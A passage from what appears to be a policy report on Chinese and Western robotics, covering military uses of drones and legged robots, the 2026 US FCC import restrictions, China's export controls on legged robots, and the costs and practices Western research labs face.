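The Army's larger ground-robot programmes use wheels or tracks. One wheeled robot follows infantry, carrying up to about 450 kilograms of supplies, and in 2024 the Army chose two companies to build prototypes of its successor. The Army also spent years developing a tracked robotic combat vehicle but shelved the plan in 2025. American military robotics has had plenty of research money but few of the large orders that make machines cheaper.

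Two days after the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, the Chinese army's newspaper called on researchers to move advanced technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster, Baptista reports. Norinco was also due to lead a new robotics consortium of central state-owned companies, which would bring Norinco's engineers into regular contact with civilian engineers.

### What happened with small drones

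Small drones are the best test of whether a civilian lead can become a military advantage. DJI and other Chinese companies already made most of the world's small civilian drones when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both armies used DJI's camera drones to find targets. DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying its drones from shops in other countries.

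Both sides then built their own attack drones for a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine alone was making more than a million a year by 2024, and most of the motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards came from China. The Chinese government could therefore affect the supply of weapons in the war. It began to tighten export rules on drones and their parts in 2023. The next year it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone.

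Ground robots use many of the same parts. China's commerce ministry says that the legged-robot items it is about to put under export control have clear military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). Unitree made roughly 25,000 quadrupeds in 2025. At that rate, it could build 10,000 in about five months. *The Robot Deficit*, from the American think tank SCSP, finds that the United States depends heavily on imported robot parts and could not quickly expand production if that supply broke down.

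A wartime order would be harder to fill than these figures suggest, because military robots need protection from rain, cold and radio jamming. China's dependence on Nvidia computers might matter less, since a robot that a soldier steers needs much less computing power than one that makes its own decisions.

The war in Ukraine shows that Chinese factories could supply other armies on a huge scale once those armies had found a cheap machine worth buying. Legged robots have not yet proved to be such a machine. The war also doesn't show how well China's own army would use drones or robots.

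### Why ground robots may be different

A robot dog crosses a battlefield slowly and with difficulty because it has to find a foothold at every step, while a drone flies over mud, wire and trenches. The table compares an attack drone with an armed robot dog. The speeds, running times, prices and success rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the factors interact.

| | Attack drone | Armed quadruped |
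|---|---|---|
| Running time and speed | 15 minutes at 60 km/h | 2 hours at 3.6 km/h |
| Distance on one battery | 15 km | 7.2 km |
| Radio range over flat ground | 47 km | 9 km |
| Price | $500 | $20,000 |
| Machines lost | 1 per trip | 1 per 4 trips |
| Trips that succeed | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Cost per success | $1,500 | $10,000 |

The drone doesn't come back, so it can use its whole range to reach a target. The quadruped has to turn round after 3.6 kilometres, or sooner with a heavy load.

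A drone can stay in radio contact over a longer distance than a ground robot because the Earth's curve and obstacles on its surface block signals near the ground. Over smooth, flat land, the maximum radio range in kilometres between two antennas is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. In the table, the operator's antenna is at 2 metres, the drone at 100 and the quadruped's antenna at half a metre. Walls, hills and trees would reduce the robot's range much further. A fibre cable avoids jamming, but a robot dragging one through rubble can snag or cut it, and a 5G link needs working masts nearby.

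The assumed loss rate comes from the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, where 46% of the humanoid teams finished. If breakdowns were equally likely at every kilometre, about 23% of those robots would fail to complete a 7-kilometre trip. The robots in the race had a prepared course and support crews, and they were not under fire.

Cost per success is a machine's price multiplied by the share of machines lost per trip, divided by the share of trips that succeed. With these figures, the quadruped would have to cost $3,000 to match the drone's cost per success. Unitree's basic Go2 is cheaper, but it isn't built to carry a rifle through a winter. A Chinese manufacturer is still more likely than an American one to get close to that price.

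Some military jobs would justify a more expensive machine. A ground robot can climb stairs inside a building, wait for hours with its motors off, or carry an explosive charge to a bunker so that no soldier has to. For hauling supplies or wounded soldiers across open country, wheels or tracks are usually cheaper and simpler than legs, and most of Ukraine's ground robots use them. If other armies make the same choice, China's motor and battery factories would still be a military asset, but its lead in humanoids would matter much less.

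## What do American and Chinese trade restrictions do to Western labs?

American labs can still buy the Unitree robots they already use, but not most foreign models released from now on. The United States stopped authorising new foreign-made mobile robots in July 2026. From 29 December China will require export licences for some legged robots and for much of the software written for them. Only the Chinese rule affects European labs.

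### How much research depends on Unitree

In late July, Burnstein's trade group, the Association for Advancing Automation, reviewed 31 research papers led by American universities that used humanoids or quadrupeds. In 28 of them the robot came from Unitree, according to KrASIA. If the papers were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 75% and 97%. It is unclear how the association chose the papers, and some of its members stand to lose from import limits, but even a biased sample would be unlikely to produce a figure that high if American labs depended little on Unitree.

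The figure applies only to legged robots. Labs that study grasping often use an arm bolted to a table, which the American rule doesn't cover. Reported buyers of Unitree robots include Harvard and MIT. American companies that develop embodied AI software also rely heavily on Chinese machines, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026).

The main reason is price. The cheapest Go2 quadruped costs about $1,600, while Boston Dynamics' Spot cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020. The real gap is smaller because Unitree reserves full programming access for research versions, which cost several times as much as the basic model. Some owners buy the basic model and bypass its software locks.

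Labs also benefit from owning the same robot as other labs. Both the Go2 and the G1 humanoid work with ROS, free software that many groups use to connect cameras, planning programs and motors. A group in Zurich can download a walking controller that a group in Pittsburgh wrote for the G1, run it with few changes and check whether it reproduces the published result. This benefit grows as more labs buy the G1, and a lab loses it if it switches to a better robot that no other lab has.

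### What the United States decided on 28 July

Nearly all electronic products give off radio waves, so a company needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it can import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get that authorisation. On 27 July a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable security risk. The FCC added these devices to the list the next day. By law it can't change the list on its own and has to act on such findings, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet.

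The definition covers ground robots that can move around and work at a distance from a human operator. They must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock, and have a sensor, control software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. Humanoids, quadrupeds, warehouse robots and heavier household robots all qualify. Fixed industrial arms, drones, road vehicles and some medical devices don't, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Sidley. A tabletop robot dog under the weight limit is also excluded.

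The rule applies to robots from every country, though it is often described as a ban on Chinese robots. A new quadruped from the Swiss company ANYbotics needs an exemption just as a new Unitree does. So does a new robot assembled in the United States, unless American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029, and parts from allied countries count as foreign.

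Humanoid makers will find that test hard to pass. The research firm Gavekal Technologies estimates that actuators account for 40% to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost. Even at 40%, a company that imports all its actuators would fail, because its American content would be only 60% if every other part were American.

### Why the G1 is still on sale

The listing blocks new authorisations but doesn't cancel old ones. Unitree obtained authorisation for the G1 in March 2025, and for the R1 and H2 humanoids in June 2026, weeks before the deadline. These dates come from *Chinese legged/humanoids banned in USA, what are the alternatives?*, an Open Robotics forum discussion in which the owner of a robot-listing site set out the records. American dealers can still import and sell these three models, as well as any version of the Go2 authorised before 28 July, so a Go2 buyer needs to know the exact version.

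A device's authorisation can be hard to check. Some devices have a public FCC number, but makers can authorise others with a signed declaration that appears in no public register. A lab that can't find a number should ask the seller for the declaration and check that it is dated before 28 July.

This protection might not last. The law firm Pillsbury contrasts the robot decision with a separate FCC proposal to stop further imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that the agency had already approved. No similar proposal is pending for robots, but the drone proposal shows that the FCC is willing to consider removing the same protection from another product.

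The table shows what the decision means for an American university.

| The lab wants to | Position since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep using a robot it owns | Allowed |
| Buy another robot of an authorised model | Allowed |
| Import a spare actuator or battery | Allowed |
| Install a security or compatibility update | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Buy an authorised model with redesigned electronics | Needs a waiver or an exemption |
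| Buy a foreign model authorised too late | Needs an exemption |

Rules that took effect in December 2025 bar companies from modifying equipment on the Covered List, with no exception for security patches. This would have blocked software updates for robots, but the FCC issued a waiver the same day it added the robots to the list (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026). The waiver covers updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot working with other software. It is less clear whether it covers updates that add a major new ability.

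No such general waiver exists for hardware. According to the testing company Nemko, a model loses its protected status and needs a new authorisation if its maker changes a physical component that contains logic, such as a processor. This is a particular problem with Unitree, which often changes its machines to improve them. American labs may be left with the G1 as it was in 2026, while European labs buy later versions. If a chip in the G1 goes out of production, Unitree may be unable to sell a version with a substitute in the United States.

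The exception for test equipment looks like a poor basis for a university research programme that wants to import newer robots. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* finds that companies may bring in small batches of unauthorised devices for product development and testing, provided that they don't market or sell them. That suits a robot maker testing its own prototype, but when a professor buys a finished robot from a dealer, the dealer is selling it.

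### Who has been exempted

A robot maker can ask the Pentagon for a conditional approval. The application must disclose the company's owners, its suppliers, and where it designed the robot and its software. It must also include a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for investment, new jobs and factory space. A company officer must certify the application, and the company must then file quarterly reports. The company cannot appeal the decision. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

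According to the forum post, the FCC had listed twelve product lines as approved by 30 October. The only humanoid among them, Lightberry's Lumi, is built on a Unitree G1. The consultant Georg Stieler had wondered whether the process would be open only to allied countries, and Lumi's approval partly answers him by showing that a product with a Chinese body can get through. It doesn't show that Unitree could win approval under its own name, and the company would have to promise an American factory to try.

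The other route is a waiver from the FCC itself. On 22 October it gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing services for Intel's customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This is probably the waiver that the law firm Wiley describes in *Covered List Roundup* as the first to permit hardware changes to an already authorised robot. Wiley expects the agency to keep considering such requests while it works on permanent rules. A university lab with one broken quadruped would have a weaker case, though, because it can't point to customers across the economy as a chip maker can.

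### How strong is the security case?

The finding behind the listing cites two risks. The first is that the United States could come to depend on foreign robots and be harmed if the supply stopped. The second is that someone could use a networked robot's cameras to watch people, or an attacker could take over the robot. According to Sidley, part of the evidence was a flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

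Unitree's own security record is poor. The Go1 had a hidden connection, and in September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up several newer models, including the Go2 and G1. Someone within radio range could use the flaw to take full control of the robot. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the component maker Novanta, says researchers also found that some models sent data to servers in China without the owner's knowledge.

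These are good reasons to keep a Unitree robot off a university's main network and out of rooms where people discuss anything confidential, but they are weaker reasons for the FCC's rule. Already authorised models with known flaws can stay on sale, and federal agencies can go on buying foreign robots, while a new Swiss robot with no known flaws can't enter without an exemption. Little argues that the problem goes beyond one company because the Chinese government has authority over all companies operating in China. That would justify a rule about China, but the FCC's rule also covers robots made in other foreign countries.

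The supply argument fits the rule better. A country that buys nearly all its research robots from one foreign company has a problem if that company stops selling. But the rule itself cuts off some of that supply before American makers have a replacement.

### Who gains and who loses

Some American manufacturers welcomed the decision. Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, called it one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern American history and asked the FCC to restrict fixed arms as well. Standard Bots makes industrial arms, so it would benefit directly from that restriction. Extending the rule to arms could affect university research more than the present rule does, because many labs that have never owned a legged robot own an imported arm.

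The restrictions hurt researchers and small companies more. Burnstein expects start-ups to pay more and to have fewer robots to choose from. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official at the University of California San Diego, sees no mechanism for replacing Chinese products with American ones and calls the decision "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution". On the Open Robotics forum, one user worried about a planned start-up and wondered about basing it in Europe.

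Chinese companies may lose less from the measure than the headlines suggested. Most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the American market and are concentrating on Asia and the Pacific, according to Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis. Unitree is more exposed than most because many of its customers are universities. Scriven thinks the measure is more likely to hold back the American humanoid industry, partly because cheap Chinese robots had been showing American customers what humanoids could do.

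Drones offer a precedent. Stieler points out that after years of restrictions on DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, and that Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Research robots might turn out differently, since labs will pay more than hobbyists. But the market for them is much smaller, which makes it harder for a new American maker to lower its costs.

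### China's export controls

China's commerce ministry condemned the American decision as protectionism and warned that it would take "necessary steps", according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. Four months later, on 30 November, the ministry and the customs administration published their own export controls. The notice applies to all countries and doesn't mention the United States. It may be retaliation, a response to the military use of robot dogs, or both.

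A Chinese exporter will need a licence for a legged robot that reaches any one of the limits in the table. The figures come from the official text, which Xinhua published in full.

| | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works reliably at | 55°C and above, or −30°C and below | same |
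| Communications | Radio station or satellite link | same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Climbing height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine. Oddly, this means that Tiangong Ultra, which averaged almost 42 kilometres an hour over 100 metres, needs no licence, while a robot dog that jumps 60 centimetres does. Humanoids on a wheeled base are also outside the hardware controls because they have no legs. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy than as arms control, because it spares the product that Chinese companies most want to export. It also fits the current state of the technology, since armies have found more use for four-legged robots than for two-legged ones.

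China therefore doesn't restrict exports of the G1, but it does restrict exports of Unitree's large B2 quadruped, which has an advertised speed of more than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). The Go2 is harder to classify. Its advertised top speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h) is just under the limit, but failing one test is enough for a robot to be restricted, and 60 centimetres is a short jump for a robot dog. Robots close to a limit can also be delayed, because the exporter has to write the actual figures on the customs form, and if customs officers doubt them, they hold the shipment until they are satisfied.

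The controls on parts are narrow. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it for one of the controlled robots, it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque, and it delivers more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight. A 3-kilogram joint would have to exceed 300 newton-metres to meet the last condition. The controls don't cover humanoid joints, because humanoids are not among the controlled robots.

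The notice also controls robot operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms, and systems for collecting data and training models if they are specially designed for legged robots of any type. It defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs, so the software controls cover humanoids. The list of controlled technology is longer and includes dexterous hands, sensors, navigation, decision-making and the coordination of several robots. A Chinese company could therefore ship a G1 without a licence but need one for its training software.

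The notice doesn't mention open-source code, published papers or joint research. Its only research exception is for motion and task control technology used in basic research. How far the rest reaches will depend on China's general export law and on how officials apply it. Some consequences seem likely even so:

- A joint project on walking is safer than one on robot hands, because the exception covers control but not hands.
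- Code that is already public will stay in use, but a Chinese company may hesitate before releasing the next version of a simulator or training system.
- Recordings such as AgiBot World are less exposed. The notice names systems for collecting data, and most people would not call a set of recordings a system.
- Unitree's updates for robots already abroad are in doubt, because a robot operating system is on the list. The FCC permits American owners to install them until 2029, but China could still require a licence to send them.

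The ministry has promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, and says it told some governments about the controls in advance. If it issues licences quickly and interprets "specially designed" narrowly, most university groups will notice little difference. A cautious company may still decide not to offer foreign students a free download because of the paperwork.

### Tariffs, bills and chips

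Tariffs matter less to labs than losing access to new robot models. President Trump's October proclamation on imported robots imposed no tariffs, and a 25% tariff on a $12,000 research quadruped would add $3,000, far less than the cost of switching to another kind of robot.

Demaitre reports that a bill introduced in November 2025 would stop the federal government from buying AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The bill would affect federal laboratories but not a university spending its own money. Groups with defence contracts have a more immediate reason to be careful, because Unitree is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

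American chip controls would affect Western labs indirectly if Washington extended them to the small Nvidia computers inside many Chinese robots. Unitree would have to use a different computer, and foreign researchers who had written their programs for Nvidia's hardware would have to adapt them. The robot would also lose its authorisation in the United States because of the new computer.

### Replacing a Go2 or a G1 in 2027

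Suppose an American lab's Go2 breaks down midway through a three-year project on walking over rubble. The robot's controller, a neural network that the lab trained in simulation, sets a target angle for each of the twelve leg joints.

Spot also has twelve leg joints, but the old controller would probably make it fall over, because its legs are longer, its body is heavier and its motors respond differently. The lab would have to build a simulated Spot, train a new controller and adjust the simulation until it matched the physical robot. It would also have to check that its licence from Boston Dynamics permits direct control of the joints. Then it would have to repeat its earlier experiments, because results from a Go2 and a Spot aren't directly comparable. Programs that only choose a direction and speed, such as route planners, would transfer much more easily.

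The table gives rough costs for the choices. Only the price of Spot is a published figure, and it dates from 2020. The other figures are assumed, including $10,000 a month for a researcher's time.

| Option | Hardware | Researcher's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with imported parts | $2,000 | 1 week, $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Buy the same authorised model | $12,000 | none | $12,000 |
| Build a robot from an open design | $8,000 | 8 months, $80,000 | $88,000 |
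| Switch to Spot | $74,500 | 4 months, $40,000 | $114,500 |

Repair is the best choice while parts are available, followed by buying the same model again. A lab that worries about losing both options could buy a spare Go2 now. At these prices, the spare is worth its cost if the lab thinks it has more than about a one in ten chance of having to switch to Spot without it. Building a robot is not cheap once the lab counts the eight months it takes, although a group that wants to study robot design would get more out of that time than one that only needs a robot to walk on rubble.

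A lab replacing a G1 has fewer choices. It can buy another, which starts at about $12,000 in China, though a fully programmable version costs considerably more. Lumi has the same body, but the lab would need to check whether Lightberry gives customers the same access to the joints. The lab could also buy another foreign humanoid that researchers use, such as Booster's K1 or T1 from China or the small OP3 from the South Korean company Robotis, if the seller can prove that the robot's authorisation came in time. American makers are hardly an option yet, because they have shipped so few humanoids and build them for factories and warehouses rather than for research.

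The loss is greater if the project involves manipulation. Recordings of a G1's arms and hands transfer poorly to a robot with different ones, so the lab might have to collect much of its training data again. A European lab in the same position could buy the newest Unitree humanoid instead. Within a few years, American groups could be comparing their results on a 2026 robot with results groups elsewhere got on its successors.

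## Which Chinese practices would help Western research?

Western governments could copy several Chinese practices without first building a parts industry on China's scale. The evidence is strongest for shared sites that collect robot data, while repeated contests are probably the cheapest to try. A cheap, standard research robot might help more laboratories than either, but it depends more than they do on suppliers that the West lacks.

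A practice is worth copying if it is clear how it speeds up research, if the evidence goes beyond a few success stories, if it works far from Shenzhen, and if it does more good than the work it would displace. The table applies these four tests to six practices.

| Practice | How it would help | Evidence | Need for Chinese suppliers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared workshops | Shorter waits for parts | One programme's own results | Moderate | Staff and unused stock |
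| Cheap common robot | More tests, shared programs | Wide use of a few models | High | Guaranteed orders |
| Shared data sites | More varied training data | Controlled experiments | Low | Trainers' wages |
| Public bodies as first customers | Steady sales and feedback | Mixed | Low to moderate | Officials' time, losing teams |
| Contests with fixed tasks | Comparable results each year | Good for one American race | Low | Researchers' time |
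| Money for factory trials | Tests with a real user | One good study from another field | Low | Fewer basic research grants |

The evidence is seldom strong, because hardly anyone has compared laboratories that had such help with similar ones that didn't.

### Workshops with parts in stock

To fix a broken joint, a lab needs a machine tool, someone who can use it and often a new bearing or gear. A shared workshop keeps all of these nearby. A Western lab that waits 17 working days for a part, as assumed earlier, takes 20 days per redesign and can try about 12 designs a year. If a shared workshop cut the wait to four days, a redesign would take seven days and the lab could try about 35 designs a year. But if half the redesigns still took 20 days because they needed a specially ordered gear, the average would be 13.5 days, or about 18 designs a year.

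The closest Western attempt was part of ECHORD++, an EU robotics programme that ran from 2013 to 2019. It opened workshops in Bristol, Paris-Saclay and the Tuscan town of Peccioli. Users filled in a few pages, typically worked with the staff for six weeks, paid nothing and kept the rights to the results. Bristol completed 43 projects, mostly for small companies, and Peccioli helped create ten start-ups, according to the programme's *Project Final Report* (2019).

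These are the programme's own figures, and not all its successes lasted. Reach Robotics, which made a gaming robot, credited the Bristol workshop with introducing it to a co-founder and useful manufacturing contacts. The company raised $10 million but closed in September 2019, a few months after the report came out. Bristol gave the workshop its own equipment instead of sharing the host laboratory's, which gave the staff control but sometimes made users wait.

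Bristol's next programme received about £1 million over three years to help 15 companies, or roughly £67,000 each. Most of that pays for engineers rather than hardware, so a workshop makes sense only where many groups will use it. Boston, Pittsburgh, Zurich and Munich have enough robotics labs to justify one. An isolated university would probably do better with a good 3D printer and a standing contract with a fast machine shop.

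### A cheap robot that many labs share

Western researchers have tried to create standard research robots before. The Italian Institute of Technology's iCub, a child-sized humanoid with an open design, reached dozens of laboratories but cost roughly €250,000. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and New York University later published plans for Solo, a small quadruped whose parts cost a few thousand euros. However, a lab has to build Solo itself, and the researchers' time can easily cost more than the parts.

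Selling a finished robot solves that problem, but the company that makes it may not survive, even if the robot is popular with researchers. The California start-up K-Scale Labs took orders for an open-source humanoid at about $9,000 but closed in late 2025 before mass-producing it. The German company Franka did much better. Its robot arm became common in research, and labs on three continents used it to record the DROID dataset. Franka still filed for insolvency in 2023, and another Munich company took it over.

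The higher price of parts is only a small part of the difficulty. *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* (Casado and Neuberger, 2025) reports that one Chinese supplier's precision reducers cost 30% to 50% less than those of the leading Japanese and German makers. If a small humanoid needed 14 reducers, at $250 each from Japan or $150 from China, buying the Japanese ones would add $1,400 to its cost, which most labs could afford.

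Low volume matters much more. A company that spends $10 million a year on design, tooling and support has to recover $20,000 from each robot if it sells 500 a year, but only $2,000 if it sells 5,000. Unitree already sells humanoids at the higher volume. A government that wanted a cheap robot from an allied country would therefore do better to guarantee orders than to subsidise gears. Buying 2,000 robots at $25,000 each would cost $50 million, a fifth of what the US National Robotics Initiative spent in 12 years.

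Such an order could also leave hundreds of labs with a poor design. Funders could reduce that risk by first buying 100 robots from each of two makers and letting researchers use them for a year. Funders should require the maker they choose to give buyers full control of the joints and to publish repair instructions, so the robots remain useful if the company fails.

### What a data site with 50 robots would cost

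Experiments by Xiaomi and others show that more varied recordings improve robot models, so the case for this practice doesn't depend on visitors' impressions. Western universities have already pooled data on a small scale for DROID, a dataset of 350 hours of recordings that took 50 people a year to make.

SCSP's *National Robotics Strategy* (2025) proposes a larger project, a "data foundry" in which a trusted third party would collect companies' industrial data and give users different levels of access. SCSP argues that the United States needs one because China can force its firms to share data. In practice, Chinese robot makers also struggle to combine their data. A shared site that uses one type of robot would avoid much of that trouble.

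The budget below is for an American site where trainers teleoperate 50 robots for one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, or 100,000 hours of robot time. As in the earlier example of a Chinese centre, they record for half of that time and reviewers accept 80% of the recordings, which leaves 40,000 usable hours.

A trainer works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays and sick leave, so the site needs 60 trainers. Each costs about $54,000 a year, based on $20 an hour for 2,080 paid hours, plus 30% for taxes and benefits. All the prices and salaries are assumptions.

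| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with control equipment | 50 sets at $50,000, lasting 3 years | $833,000 |
| Practice rooms and computers | $1.5 million, lasting 5 years | $300,000 |
| Trainers | 60 at $54,000 | $3,240,000 |
| Engineers and technicians | 10 at $130,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Data reviewers | 10 at $65,000 | $650,000 |
| Rent, power and insurance | 2,500 square metres at $250 | $625,000 |
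| Spare parts | 20% of the price of the robot sets | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$7,448,000** |

Each usable hour of recording costs about $186, and the site needs $4 million of equipment at the start. Staff account for 70% of the yearly cost, so halving the price of the robot sets would reduce the cost per hour by only about 9%. Recording for three quarters of the shift instead of half would reduce it by a third, to $124. The manager would therefore save more by reducing the time trainers spend putting objects back in place than by finding cheaper robots.

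One year's output would be more than 100 times the size of DROID and about four times the size of the data, mostly recorded by robots, that Xiaomi used in its second stage of training. But the yearly cost would be enough to fund about nine average-sized National Robotics Initiative projects, so a site that served only one university would be hard to justify.

Recording data without robots is cheaper. If a worker with a handheld gripper recorded for three quarters of the working day and reviewers accepted 80% of the recordings, wages would be about $53 per usable hour. Reviewers and equipment might raise the total to $75. Xiaomi used roughly ten times as much handheld data as robot data, so a Western site should probably send most of its staff into real homes and shops with grippers and keep fewer robots for the final training. The site would also need fewer imported machines.

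### Public bodies as first customers

A young robot company needs a buyer who will tolerate an imperfect machine and explain what is wrong with it. Cheung wants American federal agencies to be those buyers for jobs such as handling hazardous materials, maintaining nuclear sites and fighting wildfires. He sensibly adds that they should pay for a solution to a problem, not for a particular humanoid form. Cheung cites a Reuters review that found Chinese governments increased their spending on humanoids and related systems from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024.

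Europe's attempt, also part of ECHORD++, shows how slow the process can be. Barcelona's sewer operator asked for robots to inspect its tunnels, and a hospital in the city asked for robots to help assess elderly patients. Three teams worked on designs for each problem, and two of the three went on to build and test prototypes. When the programme ended, none of these four teams had a finished product. Three needed about two more years, and the fourth needed longer.

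The city and the hospital contributed staff time, but EU grants paid the developers. Neither had to decide whether to spend its own money on a robot, so the scheme is better evidence about joint development than about public purchasing.

The *PDTI Manual* (Neitz, Puig-Pey and colleagues, 2019) explains why public bodies rarely buy unfinished technology. Officials often lack technical knowledge, especially of hardware, and a competition means spending money and effort on teams that will lose. Requiring a robot also limited the choice of solutions for the hospital. According to ECHORD++, the people with the problem and the people who sign the purchase order often work in different departments.

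Paying for losing teams can still be worthwhile. Suppose a city pays one team €1 million for a 30% chance of a usable robot. Adding a second, independent team with the same cost and odds brings the total to €2 million and raises the expected cost per success from €3.3 million to €3.9 million, but it also raises the chance that at least one team succeeds to 51%.

The American armed forces are a better precedent for buying robots. They bought thousands of small tracked PackBots from the American company iRobot, many for bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan. They had an urgent problem and could order more if the robot worked. A city that wants to help local robotics but has no such problem will probably get only a demonstration.

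### Contests that repeat the same tasks

Contests work best when the organisers keep the task the same. In DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, the best entry covered about 12 kilometres. The next year, five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course. Several of the engineers later worked on commercial self-driving cars, although the race was not the only reason those cars were developed.

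DARPA's later contest for disaster robots tested more of the abilities a humanoid needs. In the 2015 final, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall and climb stairs, among other tasks. Three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and a South Korean team won the $2 million first prize. DARPA had lent several teams the same Atlas robot from Boston Dynamics, so they could compete on software without building a robot. It then ended the series, so there are no later results on the same course for measuring humanoids' progress.

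A new contest could keep the same ten household and factory tasks for five years but change the rooms and objects each time, so that teams couldn't memorise them. It should also give each robot many attempts, since ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately. In 100 attempts, a robot that succeeds half the time on average would usually score between 40% and 60%.

That many trials would be manageable. If 20 teams each made 100 attempts at ten tasks, there would be 20,000 attempts. At three minutes each, including the reset, they would take 1,000 hours, or about two and a half working weeks in ten identical rooms. The organisers could run the contest anywhere, with robots from any country, and publish a record of every human intervention.

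The main drawback of contests is that they take researchers' time away from other work. A doctoral student may spend months making one robot reliable and have little new to publish. Contests also encourage teams to focus on the tasks being tested, so they should supplement ordinary research grants rather than become a condition for getting one.

### From a laboratory prototype to a factory trial

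A factory trial exposes problems that lab tests can miss, such as dust, impatient operators and parts that arrive upside down. The EU-funded programme ECHORD++ chose 31 such projects from more than 250 proposals. Each received about €300,000 for 18 months and usually paired a developer with a company that would use the robot. Together they cost roughly €9 million, almost half of the programme's EU funding, which CORDIS's *How innovative robotics can solve pressing public sector issues* puts at nearly €20 million.

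Some of the results were useful. A system for picking parts out of bins cut cycle time by up to 36%, and a robot assistant reduced the effort of changing tyres by 63% in trials. A cheese-peeling robot was as accurate as human workers but still too slow. ECHORD++ reports that more than half of the teams were earning money from their work or expected to within one to three years. The figure would be more informative if it counted those two groups separately.

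National institutes offer similar help. Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre developed robots for tunnel installation work, which raised productivity by up to 40% and cut costs by 30%, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *UK can position robotics leader*. Those figures probably come from the best cases. CSIS gives the budget of the American ARM Institute but no results. The evidence is stronger for Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which earn much of their income from contracts. The economists Diego Comin, Georg Licht and colleagues found in 2019 that companies grew faster and became more productive after working with Fraunhofer, though their study covered far more than robotics.

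The most careful evidence on small grants comes from energy research. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared companies that narrowly won a US Department of Energy grant with those that narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost the same scores, so later differences were probably due to the money. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, but follow-on grants of about $1 million had little effect.

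If robotics works the same way, a funder should give many small grants for early trials and require companies to fund expansion from other sources. The trials would need few Chinese parts because each uses only one or two machines. Robotics funders could also repeat Howell's comparison cheaply by keeping the scores of rejected applicants and checking how those companies are doing five years later.

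### What the main proposals would fund first

Most American proposals list a plan or an office first, rather than a laboratory. A3, the trade group that Burnstein leads, lists its proposals roughly in order of priority, but it is less clear how the others are ordered.

| Source | What comes first | Most useful idea for a university lab |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | A federal robotics office, then tax breaks for robot buyers | A new version of the National Robotics Initiative |
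| SCSP | A national strategy to get more robots into use | The data foundry |
| CSIS | A national strategy that links research to factories | Closer ties to manufacturers |
| Cheung, for the Wilson Center | A national strategy, then agencies as early customers | Shared test sites in hospitals, ports and factories |
| MERICS | Watching Chinese suppliers, with no spending plan | None |

Research funding is the fifth of A3's six recommendations. The second, a tax credit for buying robots, would do little for most universities because they pay little or no income tax. It would help A3's more than 1,400 member organisations, many of which sell automation. A3 also says the US government could be a huge customer for robots because it spends over 22% of GDP, but much of that money goes to pensions, health care and interest.

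Other advocates have commercial ties too. SCSP's commission on manufacturing robots includes people from Boston Dynamics and Nvidia, according to Robohub. ITIF discloses that Rockwell Automation supports it. Casado and Neuberger write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in their essay they praise World Labs, a start-up the firm has invested in. They would first remove regulations that slow down robot companies. These interests may explain why so few of the proposals give university equipment high priority, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

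A central office might still help researchers. According to Robohub, the American problem is more the division of money among agencies with different missions than a shortage of it. One office could persuade the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NASA to share a data site that none of them would build alone. An SCSP representative told The Robot Report that many of the group's ideas need coordination more than large federal spending.

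Coordination will take time, however. SCSP's commission is due to report in March 2027 (SCSP, 2026). The national commission that Congress is considering would have a year to produce an interim report and two years to produce a final one, according to ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026). A funder could run a pilot data site or a first contest before the interim report appeared.

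### Should the West build on software instead?

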